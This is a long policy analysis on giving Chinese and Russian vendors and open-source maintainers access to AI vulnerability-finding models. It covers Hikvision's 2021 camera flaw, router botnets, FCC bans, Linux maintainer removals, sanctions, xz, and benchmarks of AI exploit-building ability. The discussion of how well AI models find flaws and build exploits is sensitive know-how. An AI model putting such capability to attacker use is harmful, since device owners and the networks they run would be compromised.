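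Estimates of exposure through home routers mostly rely on sales. The TP-Link brand and the Chinese company Xiaomi dominate the world's retail market for Wi-Fi equipment, according to early 2026 shipment data from the research firm Counterpoint, which ITHome reproduces. TP-Link's share of the American market is disputed. Some reports put it at 65 percent or more. The company says it is about 30 percent, according to Krebs on Security's *Drilling Down on Uncle Sam's Proposed TP-Link Ban* (2025). It has also cited an estimate of under 10 percent of home Wi-Fi routers in North America, according to Tom's Hardware's *TP-Link routers face potential U.S. ban over alleged China-related national security concerns*.

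The company's two numbers could both be right, because many households get their router from their internet provider. If shops sold only a third of all home routers, 30 percent of shop sales would be 10 percent of the total. A 65 percent share would require a much narrower definition of the market. Whether TP-Link counts as a rival-state vendor is also disputed.

Sales figures don't show how old the devices in use are. Worldwide router shipments in early 2026 were 34 percent below their 2021 peak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Global consumer Wi-Fi router shipments fell 6% in Q1 2026*. So many of the routers now in use were probably bought during the pandemic, and some no longer get updates.

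Hikvision is the world's largest supplier of video surveillance equipment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Hikvision Fortifies IoT Security Protocols as Western Sanctions Pressure Global Surveillance Giant* (2026). In 2021 the review site Top10VPN used internet scans to count about 4.8 million networks with Hikvision devices in 191 countries outside China, with the United States and Vietnam among the countries with the most. These scans miss cameras behind a firewall and count each network once, however many cameras it has. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, sent freedom-of-information requests to public bodies and reported in 2022 that 73 percent of the local councils that replied used cameras from Hikvision or its Chinese competitor Dahua. Both counts are old, but they may still be useful because many of the cameras are old too.

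Huawei and ZTE sell to phone companies instead of households. The research firm Dell'Oro estimated that Huawei took about 31 percent of the world's telecom equipment revenue in 2024 and ZTE about 11 percent, though much of that came from China. In Germany, Huawei supplied 59 percent of the 5G radio equipment in 2022, according to the consultancy Strand Consult. German carriers have agreed to remove Chinese parts from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026, but have until 2029 to replace the software that manages the antennas. People often repeat that Huawei built 70 percent of Africa's 4G networks, but it's hard to find out how anyone measured this.

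Small rural carriers own most of the remaining Huawei and ZTE equipment in the United States. Nikakhtar (2024), in *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, reports that Congress first provided $1.9 billion to replace it, less than half the real cost, and that 15 percent of the approved projects had not started by May 2023. Congress added about $3 billion at the end of 2024. Carriers employ engineers who can install patches, so a flaw is less likely to remain unpatched for years in a phone network than in a shop's camera.

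Counting by brand also misses components. Nikakhtar told a congressional commission that Quectel, a Chinese company, is the world's largest supplier of the small modules that connect devices to mobile networks, and that American devices contain millions of them. A flaw in such a module could affect a payment terminal or an electricity meter sold under a non-Chinese brand.

### A Hikvision flaw, from discovery to botnet

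In June 2021 a researcher who publishes as Watchful IP found a flaw in the web server that runs the settings page on many Hikvision cameras. The server passed text from a visitor's request to the camera's operating system without filtering it, so an attacker could insert a command without a password and gain more control over the camera than its owner had. The flaw, now listed as CVE-2021-36260, had been in some firmware since at least 2016. The AI system that Zhang, Chen and colleagues built for router firmware looks for this pattern, so a scan by a current model would quite likely have found it.

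Watchful IP reported the flaw to Hikvision privately and did not think it was a deliberate backdoor. Hikvision released fixed firmware in September, about three months later. Owners or their installers then had to find the file for their model and load it onto each camera.

Attackers began using the flaw before many owners had fixed it. Working exploit code was public by October. In December the security company Fortinet reported that a botnet called Moobot was using the flaw to take over cameras. In January 2022 the American cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalog of those that attackers are known to use.

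In August 2022, eleven months after Hikvision patched a flaw in its cameras, the security company CYFIRMA examined a sample of about 285,000 Hikvision devices that anyone could reach over the internet. More than 80,000 (28 percent), belonging to some 2,300 organizations in 100 countries, were still vulnerable. The other 72 percent had not necessarily installed the patch, because some firmware never had the flaw. The sample is also weak evidence about cameras behind a firewall, which are harder to attack but may be just as out of date.

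Hikvision already knew about the flaw and had released a patch for most of those 80,000 devices, which is what early access to AI would help it do. An AI model might have helped Hikvision release the patch in less than three months, but it would not have helped during the eleven months after the release.

Some cameras eventually stop getting patches. Hikvision's *Service Strategy for Discontinued Hardware Product* says the company "may" provide firmware updates for a discontinued model until its end-of-service date. A buyer who keeps the camera after that can't count on a patch, even if the vendor has good security tools.

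Hikvision also has a closer connection to China's vulnerability databases than the 48-hour rule requires. ChinaTechNews reported that in 2026 it received a national database's highest technical support certification for the tenth year in a row. The database's name matches CNNVD, which the Ministry of State Security runs. Anyone who wants to give Hikvision a Mythos-class model should therefore assume it already has a working relationship with the ministry.

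### Chinese state groups also use old American routers

State hackers take over home devices mainly to hide where their attacks come from. A company in Ohio is less likely to notice a login attempt if it comes from a router across town than if it comes from Chengdu.

In September 2024 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had disrupted a botnet of more than 200,000 devices. A Beijing company ran the botnet, and American officials linked it to the Chinese hacking group Flax Typhoon. It included Hikvision cameras and TP-Link routers, but also routers from Asus, a Taiwanese company, and cameras from Sweden's Axis and Japan's Panasonic. The next month Microsoft described another network, which several Chinese groups used to guess passwords. It had about 8,000 hijacked devices at a time, most of them TP-Link routers.

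This shows that Chinese hackers can break into TP-Link routers, but not that TP-Link helped them or that they chose the brand for any reason other than its popularity. TechRadar's *The router wars are heating up* reports that TP-Link has sued its American competitor Netgear, alleging that Netgear misrepresented a Microsoft report to link TP-Link to Chinese state hacking. Both companies have a commercial interest in whether people believe that link exists.

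Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that broke into American water, power and transport companies, hid its traffic behind hundreds of home and small-office routers in the United States. Most were old Cisco and Netgear models that the manufacturers no longer supported. The FBI removed the malware in the winter of 2023–24, but no patches were available, and a router could be infected again after a restart.

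Russian military intelligence took over a Moobot botnet of routers made by Ubiquiti, another American company, without needing a flaw in the product. The routers' owners had never changed the default password.

A router's age and settings therefore seem to matter at least as much as where its maker is based. Even if Cisco had found every flaw in its current products in 2022, the unsupported routers that Volt Typhoon used would still have been vulnerable.

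### What American bans do to security updates

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorize most radio devices before anyone can sell them in the United States. It keeps a Covered List of equipment that Congress or national security officials have judged an unacceptable risk, and it refuses to authorize new models of that equipment. Equipment from Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision and Dahua has been on the list since 2021.

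In December 2025 the FCC began listing whole categories of products by where they are made, starting with foreign-made drones. It added foreign-made home routers on March 23, 2026. The rules for these categories name no country, but according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), they are widely understood to target China. They reach much further than China, because no home Wi-Fi router is entirely American-made, as Hively (2026) reports in *There isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made*.

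The March listing of foreign-made consumer routers, which the government had judged a security risk, would have cut off security patches for millions of them, including ones bought in 2024. In October 2025 the FCC had barred changes to equipment on the list, and a firmware update can count as a change even if it is too minor to need a filing. *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer-Grade Routers to Covered List*, a law firm's guide, explains that this could stop updates to devices the agency had already authorized.

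The FCC issued a waiver the same day. In May it extended the waiver until at least January 1, 2029, in the notice *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026). Under the waiver, manufacturers may keep patching vulnerabilities in any foreign-made router that the agency authorized before the listing, including TP-Link's.

Companies named individually on the list have no such waiver. The FCC's July order, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), requires these companies to apply for a new certification before they change any device, and bars them from changing covered equipment at all. On paper, Hikvision therefore can't patch a camera that an American police department bought for its station, even though the FCC lets the department keep using it.

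| Equipment | New models | Older authorized models | Security updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and ZTE | Banned | Import and sale banned | Not allowed under current rules |
| Hikvision and Dahua | Blocked until the FCC approves a plan to keep them out of sensitive uses | Import and sale banned for sensitive uses | Not allowed for sensitive uses; otherwise they need a new certification |
| Foreign-made home routers | Banned without an exemption | Sale still allowed | Allowed until at least 2029 |

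In the same July document, the FCC proposed letting all covered equipment it has already authorized receive security updates. It also asked whether to exclude the companies it lists by name. The drone maker DJI had told the agency that its products would become less safe without updates. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies wanted every change by a listed company to go through full certification, so that the company couldn't tamper with a device after approval. Both dangers are real, but when criminals are already using a known flaw in a camera, a long wait for certification seems worse than the risk of tampering.

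In June, the FCC also banned imports and sales of the older models that the named companies could still sell. FDD (2026) describes this as a ban on virtually all of their equipment. The ban is narrower for Hikvision and Dahua, and under it a shop can still buy an older Hikvision camera. For these two companies, the notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026), covers only uses such as policing and government buildings. Critical infrastructure was to be added once the FCC had defined the term, which it did in July.

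On December 2, Security Today's *Hikvision to Withdraw from U.S. Security Camera Marketplace* (2026) reported that Hikvision had confirmed it would stop supplying cameras to the American market. Dahua's American subsidiary has already dissolved, according to Bosch in *FCC Clears Luminys Equipment, Ends National Security Review*.

The June notice lets owners keep using equipment they have already bought, but they may now have more trouble maintaining it. One installer told the FCC that Hikvision products brought in all of its revenue. If the installer closes, its customers will lose the people most likely to update their cameras. Canada has gone further in its government buildings, banning Hikvision products and checking for old ones so that nobody keeps using them, SecurityWeek reported.

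A sales ban therefore reduces a country's exposure only as old devices wear out, and in the meantime it can make each remaining device less safe. An American ban has no direct effect on cameras in Brazil, but it could indirectly make them less safe if the vendor spends less on security after losing the American market, or safer if the vendor works harder to reassure its remaining buyers.

### Eoyang's case for inspecting products one by one

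Officials worry that a Chinese manufacturer could hide a backdoor in a product, or use its knowledge of the design to add one later. Mieke Eoyang, who argued against broad import bans in July 2026, replies that a Mythos-class model would probably find the backdoor before anyone used it, and that a company that refused to close it would lose its customers' trust for good. A buyer who can examine a Chinese product as closely as an American one can choose on price and performance. Eoyang suggests checking the battery systems in data centers this way, producer by producer.

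Some checks of this kind already exist. In July, Hikvision (2026) announced that its DeepinView cameras had received a certificate under EUCC, the European Union's cybersecurity certification scheme. A certificate covers particular products, so it is weak evidence of how secure Hikvision's cheaper cameras are.

The FCC also reviews some foreign routers company by company. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers* that Asus has permission to introduce new foreign-made models until March 2028, while TP-Link had no such permission in September. Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers* reports that those two companies have since received exemptions too. Applicants have to disclose their ownership and submit a plan for moving production to the United States, but moving production wouldn't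 make the firmware any safer.

Eoyang's argument works best for large buyers such as telecom companies. A shopkeeper can't inspect anything, but could benefit if a large buyer inspects the same product and publishes the result. AI models still miss flaws when they don't have the source code, so a clean result would be reassuring but not conclusive. A well-designed backdoor may also look like an ordinary programming mistake, but that matters less than it seems because the vendor has to repair it either way.

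Timing is a bigger problem, because Eoyang is describing a world in which everyone has such models. During an early-access period, a Brazilian telecom company without access can't use the best model to inspect its routers, and the vendor can't use it to repair them.

Later updates can also make an inspection out of date. A camera that passes on Monday may receive new firmware on Tuesday. Jordan Schneider, replying to Eoyang, adds that a 2027 model might create exploits that a 2026 model couldn't find. A large customer could hold back each update and have an AI compare it with the previous version. This worked well for finding repaired flaws in the test by Wijayadi and colleagues, but finding a flaw that someone has deliberately added and disguised may be harder. Any flaw that the update repairs also stays open while the customer checks.

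Households need updates to install automatically, so no one at home has time to check them first. An outside laboratory could check each update once for everyone and publish a fingerprint of the approved file. This would work only if the vendor designed its devices to reject any other file, because otherwise the vendor could send a different file to a chosen target.

Schneider's other objection would apply even to routers with perfect code. A country that buys all its routers from a rival depends on that rival for replacements, and the rival can threaten to stop selling them. A country without factories of its own also can't increase production in a war. Schneider thinks many bans officially justified by cybersecurity also serve as industrial policy, and the FCC's demand for plans to move production supports this.

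Countries that buy products from a rival state depend on it for patches as well as hardware. If Beijing ordered Hikvision to stop serving a country during a crisis, the cameras there would keep working, but any flaws found afterward would go unfixed. That is a good reason for a government to buy its next cameras elsewhere, but not to leave its present ones unpatched while relations are still normal.

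### How much could a vendor's access to AI fix?

Early access would help most with devices that the vendor hasn't sold yet. If Hikvision had found the 2021 flaw in 2016, it could have shipped five years of new cameras without the flaw, and their owners wouldn't have had to install a patch.

The earlier example with invented numbers was too optimistic about devices already in use because it assumed that every owner eventually gets the patch. Suppose instead that 30 percent of the devices no longer receive updates, and that 60 percent of the owners of the remaining devices install a patch when it comes out. Then only 42 percent of the devices ever get the patch, and the rest stay open to criminals and to the state for the whole year. The table also assumes that the state exploits one in 20 of the flaws it learns about, instead of all of them.

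| Policy | Break-ins if every device gets the patch | Break-ins if 42 percent do |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | 90,400 | 96,900 |
| Notify-only | 61,600 | 87,700 |
| Supervised access | 40,900 | 87,700 |

In the first column, supervised access prevents about 49,500 more break-ins than exclusion. In the second, it prevents about 9,200 more, roughly a tenth of the total, and does no better than notify-only. If the state exploited every flaw it learned about, exclusion would be the best of the three, because the state would learn of the flaws while most devices would never get the repairs.

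Even these numbers may overstate the benefit of access, because they leave out the clues that each patch gives attackers. If a vendor used AI to publish 70 patches in a year, attackers would get 70 such clues, and cameras that never update would become easier targets.

Early access would therefore be much more useful if more devices installed updates. If automatic updates raised installation among supported devices from 60 to 90 percent, supervised access would prevent about 23,800 break-ins compared with exclusion, more than twice as many as at 60 percent. As a condition of access, an AI company could require a camera maker to turn on automatic updates and promise patches for a fixed number of years after the last sale. Early access would not help cameras already past their end-of-service date, which would need a firewall or a replacement.

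## What happened when sanctions cut off open-source maintainers and bug reporters

Routers and cameras from every country contain open-source code, and some of the people who maintain that code live in Russia or China. In October 2024 the Linux kernel project removed a group of Russian developers from its list of maintainers because of sanctions. In 2020 a Chinese security company that had reported hundreds of flaws to Microsoft almost disappeared from Microsoft's public credits, a month after the US government restricted exports to it. Both cases suggest what happens to repairs and flaw reports when a government limits who may work together, though neither involved AI.

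### The Linux removals of October 2024

The kernel's source code includes a text file called MAINTAINERS, which lists who looks after each part of the kernel, the files it covers and its mailing list. Developers use the file to decide where to send a patch, so someone who isn't listed may not hear about a flaw in code they wrote.

On October 18, 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior developers, posted a patch that removed "some entries due to various compliance requirements". Kroah-Hartman added that the entries could come back "if sufficient documentation is provided". The patch didn't specify which requirements or what documentation.

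The patch removed eleven people from the file: nine maintainers and two reviewers, who check other people's changes. Kexy Biscuit (2024), a developer at AOSC, a group that makes its own version of Linux, listed all eleven in a proposal to undo the patch. Every address ending in .ru disappeared from the file, according to *It was EVERYONE who have .ru in their domain to be removed* (kirr, 2024), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN. Only one of the eleven, Serge Semin, had used an address that wasn't Russian.

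Kexy Biscuit complained that nobody had reviewed the patch in public and that it had entered the kernel with a set of unrelated changes. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over what goes into it, refused to undo it. In a reply on October 23, Torvalds (2024) blamed "Russian trolls" for many of the complaints, wrote that the requirements were "not just a US thing", and asked whether anyone expected him, a Finn, to support Russian aggression.

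The next day Semin posted a farewell, *Official statement regarding recent Greg’ commit 6e90b675cf942e from Serge Semin*. He wrote that a senior maintainer had answered his private questions with little more than "sanctions", "sorry" and "talk to your (company) lawyer". James Bottomley, another longtime kernel developer, then apologized for how the project had handled the removals and summarized the legal advice it had received, in a message that Cai (2024) quotes in full. Under that advice, developers couldn't be in the file if their employer was on the US Treasury's list of sanctioned parties, was subject to a sanctions program, or belonged to a listed company. Semin's employer was on the list. LWN readers thought the company was Baikal Electronics, a Russian chip designer.

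This explains Semin's removal better than some of the others. Three of the eleven used mail.ru, a webmail service like Gmail, and another used a personal domain, so their addresses didn't show who employed them. Kroah-Hartman may have known more about them than the addresses revealed, but it looks as if the project removed Russian addresses first and left their owners to prove that sanctions didn't apply. By early November the project had reinstated at least one maintainer, Abylay Ospan, who had looked after drivers for television tuners.

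Bottomley offered the others an entry in the kernel's credits file and hoped that the Treasury wouldn't also make the project delete code they had already written. Cai, who had contributed to Linux, accepted that the project had to obey the law but thought that Bottomley's explanation should have come first and that Torvalds owed an apology to the people dismissed as trolls.

### Code that lost its contact

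The patch left the code in the kernel but deleted 21 entries and removed single names from five others. The deleted entries included those for several network chip drivers, the UFS file system, and PPTP, an old way of connecting to a private network over the internet.

Uytterhoeven (2024), a kernel developer, pointed out that deleting an entry also deleted its mailing list, so people would forget to send later patches there. Uytterhoeven proposed restoring the entries for drivers of chips made by Renesas, a Japanese company. Kroah-Hartman approved new entries for some of the drivers that omitted the removed maintainers, according to *Why remove whole entries?* (DemiMarie, 2024).

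The removals did the least damage where people already shared the work. If an AI model had found a flaw in the PPTP driver that week, whoever reported it would no longer have found the driver's maintainer listed and would have had to write to the kernel's general networking developers. They could repair the flaw, but they might never have worked on that driver. A flaw in the code for Alpha, an old type of processor, would have caused less trouble because two other maintainers were still listed.

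### What sanctioned developers may still send

The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (January 2025) sets out what American developers may do under sanctions rules, which they can break without knowing the rules exist. Most US sanctions exempt "informational materials", which generally seem to include open-source code. A developer at a sanctioned company may therefore send an unsolicited patch, and the project may improve and use it. But the project shouldn't discuss the patch with the developer, help diagnose the problem or ask for new code, because the government could treat that as a service to the company.

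If the patch works on new chips but fails on old ones, the maintainers can't write back to ask why. They have to fix it themselves or drop it. The foundation also warns against accepting patches that mainly benefit a sanctioned company's own products, such as a driver for its processor, or blocked patches resubmitted from someone else's account.

The Treasury hasn't issued clear guidance on how sanctions apply to open source, so this is partly interpretation. The foundation has since turned it into a standing guide, *US OFAC Sanctions and Open Source Collaboration*.

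A flaw report is legally riskier than a patch. People who report flaws privately are usually asking the maintainer to write a fix, and the foundation says the exemption doesn't cover asking a sanctioned company's developer to create or change code. A cautious lawyer would probably advise an American who found a flaw not to exchange the usual questions and drafts with such a developer, even if the flaw affected American hospitals.

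These limits depend on the developer's employer and its owners, except in places sanctioned as a whole, such as Iran. A Russian who works for a company without sanctioned owners can discuss a patch as freely as anyone else. Treasury sanctions also don't automatically cover companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Chinese technology companies are more often on that list than under Treasury sanctions, so their engineers can usually keep reporting flaws, although one such company largely stopped appearing in Microsoft's credits for reported flaws.

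### How Microsoft lost its most productive Chinese source

Scott, Brackett and colleagues (2022), in *Dragon tails*, an Atlantic Council study, tested whether China's 2021 regulations made Chinese researchers report fewer flaws to foreign companies. They collected the public notices in which companies thank outsiders for reporting flaws, which gave them 14,740 records from Apple, 4,355 from Microsoft, 3,307 from Red Hat (which sells a version of Linux to businesses), 1,363 from VMware and 335 from F5. They matched each credited organization to a country and looked for changes around July 2020, when they believe the reporting duty first appeared in a draft law; July 2021, when China published the regulations; and September 2021, when the regulations took effect.

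Apple's and VMware's records showed no significant change at any of these dates, and F5 credited no Chinese organizations. Chinese credits at Red Hat fell sharply in April 2017, much too early to match any of them. Only Microsoft's record showed a matching drop, with credits to Chinese organizations falling from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July and staying low.

The researchers used CausalImpact, a statistical tool from Google, to estimate how many credits the Chinese organizations would have received if nothing had changed. They based the estimate on everyone else's later credits and on how closely the two groups' credits had risen and fallen together in the months before July 2020. The tool predicted about 27 credits a month, with a 95 percent range of 21 to 34, but the actual average was 11. Over the roughly 20 months that followed, Chinese organizations received 213 credits, 61 percent fewer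 than the predicted 549.

When the researchers broke the total down by company, China's regulations looked like a poor explanation.

| Credited by Microsoft | Before July 2020 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qihoo 360 | 691 | 11 |
| Tencent | 190 | 11 |
| Baidu | 30 | 3 |
| Alibaba | 25 | 5 |
| All Chinese companies | 1,090 | 230 |

The first column probably covers a longer period than the second, so the totals exaggerate the change. But in the monthly figures, nearly all of the sudden drop comes from Qihoo 360, a security company that the US had put on the Entity List on June 5, 2020. Baidu's and Alibaba's credits had stopped in early 2019, Tencent's continued for a few months after July, and two smaller Chinese companies more than doubled theirs. If China's draft law had been the cause, these companies' credits would probably have fallen at about the same time.

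Microsoft had also cut some of its rewards for reporting flaws that year, but the second round of cuts came ten days after Qihoo's drop. In the preceding months, three-quarters of the flaws Qihoo found let an attacker gain more control of a computer, and other companies kept reporting flaws of that kind.

Scott and colleagues conclude that China's regulations had a smaller and less consistent effect than one might expect, and that the American listing probably caused most of the fall at Microsoft. The evidence for the second conclusion has gaps. CausalImpact can show that something changed in July 2020, but not which of several events that summer caused it. The researchers call their analysis a proof of concept, and they gave CausalImpact one comparison series, while its developers recommend five to twenty. They also didn't assign individuals to countries, although about a quarter of the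 entries in the three largest sets of records credited only individuals. The Microsoft figures seem to end about six months after the regulations took effect, too soon to detect a slow change in behavior or much reaction to Alibaba's punishment over Log4j.

Microsoft's credits may also undercount Qihoo's reports. As Qihoo's credits disappeared, the number of flaws that Microsoft credited to nobody, or to people without a known country, rose by a similar amount. The increase in uncredited flaws lasted about five months. Microsoft may have been fixing flaws that Qihoo had already reported, without naming the company, until the backlog ran out.

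Even so, Qihoo had earned more than 60 percent of the credits Microsoft gave Chinese researchers for reporting flaws, and those credits stopped soon after the company was listed. The listing restricted exports to Qihoo but not flaw reports from it, and a Qihoo researcher was still reporting flaws to VMware in 2022. Microsoft probably needs those reports less today because it can search its own code with Mythos, but losing them would do more harm to an open-source project with two volunteers and no such model.

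### Two packages maintained from Russia

Developers use fast-glob to find files whose names match a pattern. More than 5,000 projects include it, and it gets about 70 million downloads a week, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Russia-based Yandex employee oversees open-source software approved for DOD use* (2025). The article reports research by Hunted Labs, an American company that checks its customers' software for foreign influence. Hunted Labs found fast-glob in at least 30 packages that the Pentagon had approved for its developers. Fast-glob's only maintainer, Denis Malinochkin, works in Russia for Yandex, a large technology company.

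Hunted Labs found no malicious code, but its co-founder Hayden Smith said that relying on a single maintainer would be "extremely risky" anywhere. George Barnes, a former deputy director of the NSA who is now president of an investment firm that backs Hunted Labs, said that Malinochkin might be perfectly honest but has to live under Russian law. Malinochkin replied that the work on fast-glob began before the job at Yandex and has never been part of it, that anyone can inspect the code, and that "nobody has ever asked me to manipulate fast-glob". The warning changed little, and in October 2026 Ecosyste.ms, a database of open-source projects, still listed Malinochkin as the owner and dated the latest update to that month.

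The other package, easyjson, has stronger links to a Russian company. It converts data to and from JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange information. According to *The Russian Open Source Project That We Can’t Live Without*, a 2025 report by Hunted Labs, easyjson's developers are in Moscow and work for VK, an internet company that Russian state-owned entities control. Cybersecurity Help's *Widely used Easyjson tool tied to Russia’s VK poses national security risk* lists Kubernetes, which many companies use to run their online services, among the systems that use easyjson. A flaw in easyjson could therefore affect companies that have no dealings with VK.

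The United States has sanctioned VK's chief executive, but that alone doesn't extend the sanctions to the company. Under the Treasury's rule, they apply to a company if sanctioned parties own 50 percent or more of it, so someone who wants to discuss a flaw with easyjson's maintainers would first have to trace VK's owners.

Anchore's *easyjson and foreign influence should we panic* (2025) finds "zero cause for concern at this time" over fast-glob and not much over easyjson. Anchore sells software security tools, so it has no obvious commercial reason to play down the risk. Anchore is right that a maintainer's address is not evidence of an attack. But the owners of a package can change it for everyone who installs updates automatically, so a company that waits for evidence may install a bad update before any appears.

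### What a nationality check would have found in xz

XZ Utils is a free compression tool that many versions of Linux include. In early 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan hid a backdoor in it, after spending years earning trust within the project and becoming one of its maintainers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it after noticing that remote logins were taking slightly too long. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person.

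In December 2025 Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, asked the White House's national cyber director to "track contributions from developers in adversary nations", according to Senator Cotton's office (2025). His letter cites both xz and fast-glob as examples (Cotton, 2025). The proposed tracking would find Malinochkin immediately, because the developer's public profile names Yandex. It would find Jia Tan only if the attacker lived in an adversary nation and disclosed it, and the attacker may have lived elsewhere. Investigators can infer very little from a Chinese-looking name, because a spy from any country could have chosen it.

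AI companies' identity checks are stricter than that. A project that asked for a passport and a live photo would stop an attacker who had only an email address. An intelligence service could still issue a genuine passport in a false name, or pay a citizen of an eligible country to apply. Such a check would have made the xz attack harder, but it probably wouldn't have stopped a patient government.

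Where somebody lives is more relevant to the danger Barnes described, in which officials pressure an honest maintainer. Malinochkin's point about open code is a reasonable answer to worries about tampering, because a malicious change leaves something for others to find. (They would have to check the packaged release too, since part of the xz backdoor wasn't in the public repository.) It doesn't help much with leaks, because a maintainer who receives a private report of a serious flaw can show it to an official without changing any code.

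### Getting a repair to a maintainer in Russia

If Mythos finds a serious flaw in fast-glob, Anthropic could work through a foundation, give the model to Malinochkin, or give it to a developer in an eligible country who would pass on the fix.

Glasswing offered access through the Linux Foundation, whose Alpha-Omega project contacted Daniel Stenberg, the Swedish lead developer of curl. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) says he signed a contract and waited weeks without getting access. Someone who already had the model then scanned curl and sent him a report. Stenberg didn't think it mattered much that he couldn't use the model himself, because he had little time to experiment with prompts anyway. A busy maintainer in Russia might feel the same. The foundation could also pay people to check findings, but it has to obey American sanctions, and it has no authority over fast-glob,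 which belongs to Malinochkin's personal account.

Giving Malinochkin the model would equip the person who knows the code best and can publish the repair. Both AI companies' country lists rule this out, and the benefit would be fairly small because an outsider can read all of the package's code. Giving a maintainer access would help more with a hardware driver, because the maintainer may be one of the few people who own the device and can test a repair on it.

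The third option works well if the colleague can also accept changes to the project. For the Alpha code in Linux, a maintainer in an eligible country could have found a flaw, fixed it and published the patch before a Russian co-maintainer needed to know. For fast-glob, the colleague would have to send the patch to Malinochkin and wait. A finished patch with a test should still leave the Russian state less time to use the flaw than a report alone would, because Malinochkin could publish the patch the same day. If Malinochkin refused or didn't answer, the colleague could publish a fixed copy of the project under another name, but thousands of projects would have to switch to it.

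A second maintainer would make all of this easier, but Jia Tan got into xz by offering to help its one overworked maintainer. A project in any country should therefore look for somebody whom other developers have met or whose employer they can contact, and have two people approve each release.

The AI companies' terms for open source already favor sending findings over giving access. Anthropic requires identity and country checks for direct access but asks for less from projects that use its OSS Scanner. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that a curl maintainer submitted a request on the service's public page in late October and Anthropic soon enrolled the project. The post doesn't mention an identity check. It is unclear whether Anthropic would enroll a project whose only maintainer works for Yandex.

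Anthropic's credits for open-source security could pay for an intermediary. SecurityWeek reports that the credits go to organizations that help maintainers, and TNW (2026) reports that they can cover patching live flaws in widely used projects. A group in Germany could therefore apply for credits to scan fast-glob and write the patches. The money wouldn't have to go to anyone in Russia, but Malinochkin would still have to accept the patches.

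OSS Scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email, with code to reproduce them and, in many cases, suggested patches. Curl's team confirmed only five, all of low severity. If an enrolled project had a maintainer in Moscow or Shenzhen, the local authorities could obtain details of every unrepaired flaw at once from such an email. Sending serious findings a few at a time, as in a supervised session, would reduce this risk, especially if each came with a tested patch.

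Stenberg posted all 45 reports publicly over several days so that anyone could help. For minor flaws, this makes the maintainer's nationality almost irrelevant, because officials in Beijing learn of them no earlier than everyone else. Publicly posting a flaw as serious as the one in Log4j would give criminals time to exploit it before it was repaired.

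## What exclusion achieves when China has its own models

Denis Malinochkin, who maintains fast-glob, can't open a Claude account in Russia, but he can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anyone can run it without asking Moonshot. Keeping somebody out of an American program therefore matters only until they can get an equally good model elsewhere. Recent estimates of that delay range from three to seven months, partly because they measure different abilities.

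### How far behind the Chinese models are

The shortest estimate covers general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score on a broad index and finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows each day until a better open model appears. Chinese companies could use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service from October 24, so their wait was 53 days.

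Chinese models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability. The research group Epoch AI combines results from cybersecurity tests into one index. In mid-October, before K3.1 Pro came out, the open model with the highest score was GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai. Closed models had reached the same level six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of four months as of May.

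In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI measures this gap by giving models hacking tasks and looking for the older closed model that did equally well. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model released four months before it. On simulated company networks, it matched one almost seven months older. Breaking into one of these networks takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives the network result less weight because it comes from fewer tests, and nobody was defending the networks.

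The newest result is more useful for judging exclusion because it involves a Mythos model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, so Chinese companies could use a model with roughly the same ability to attack networks about four and a half months later. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic's chief executive had suggested in the spring that Chinese developers could match Mythos within 6 to 12 months. They took about six and a half months, counting from the release of Mythos Preview in April.

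The gap also depends on the task. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives the scores Z.ai published in August.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: building exploits for real flaws | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attack tasks completed in a six-hour test | 130 | 247 |

A camera maker mainly needs to find flaws, though it also needs some exploits to tell real flaws from false alarms. An intelligence service needs working exploits. On these numbers, giving Hikvision access to Mythos 5 in August would have only slightly improved its ability to find flaws, but would have given anyone who could use the account a much better tool for building exploits. That is a good argument for keeping the company out. The argument would be stronger if CyberGym were a harder test, because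 the best models now score so high on it that it may hide real differences between them.

Chinese models are improving quickly at building exploits too. According to The Decoder, American and British government testers tried Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July. It scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench and never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks. The leading American models gained full control in 20 of them.

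### Models that only their developers can test

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can use in some form. American labs have stronger models they haven't released, so their true lead may be longer, as Raschka acknowledges. Developers can also train models for public tests, so results on those tests may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions.

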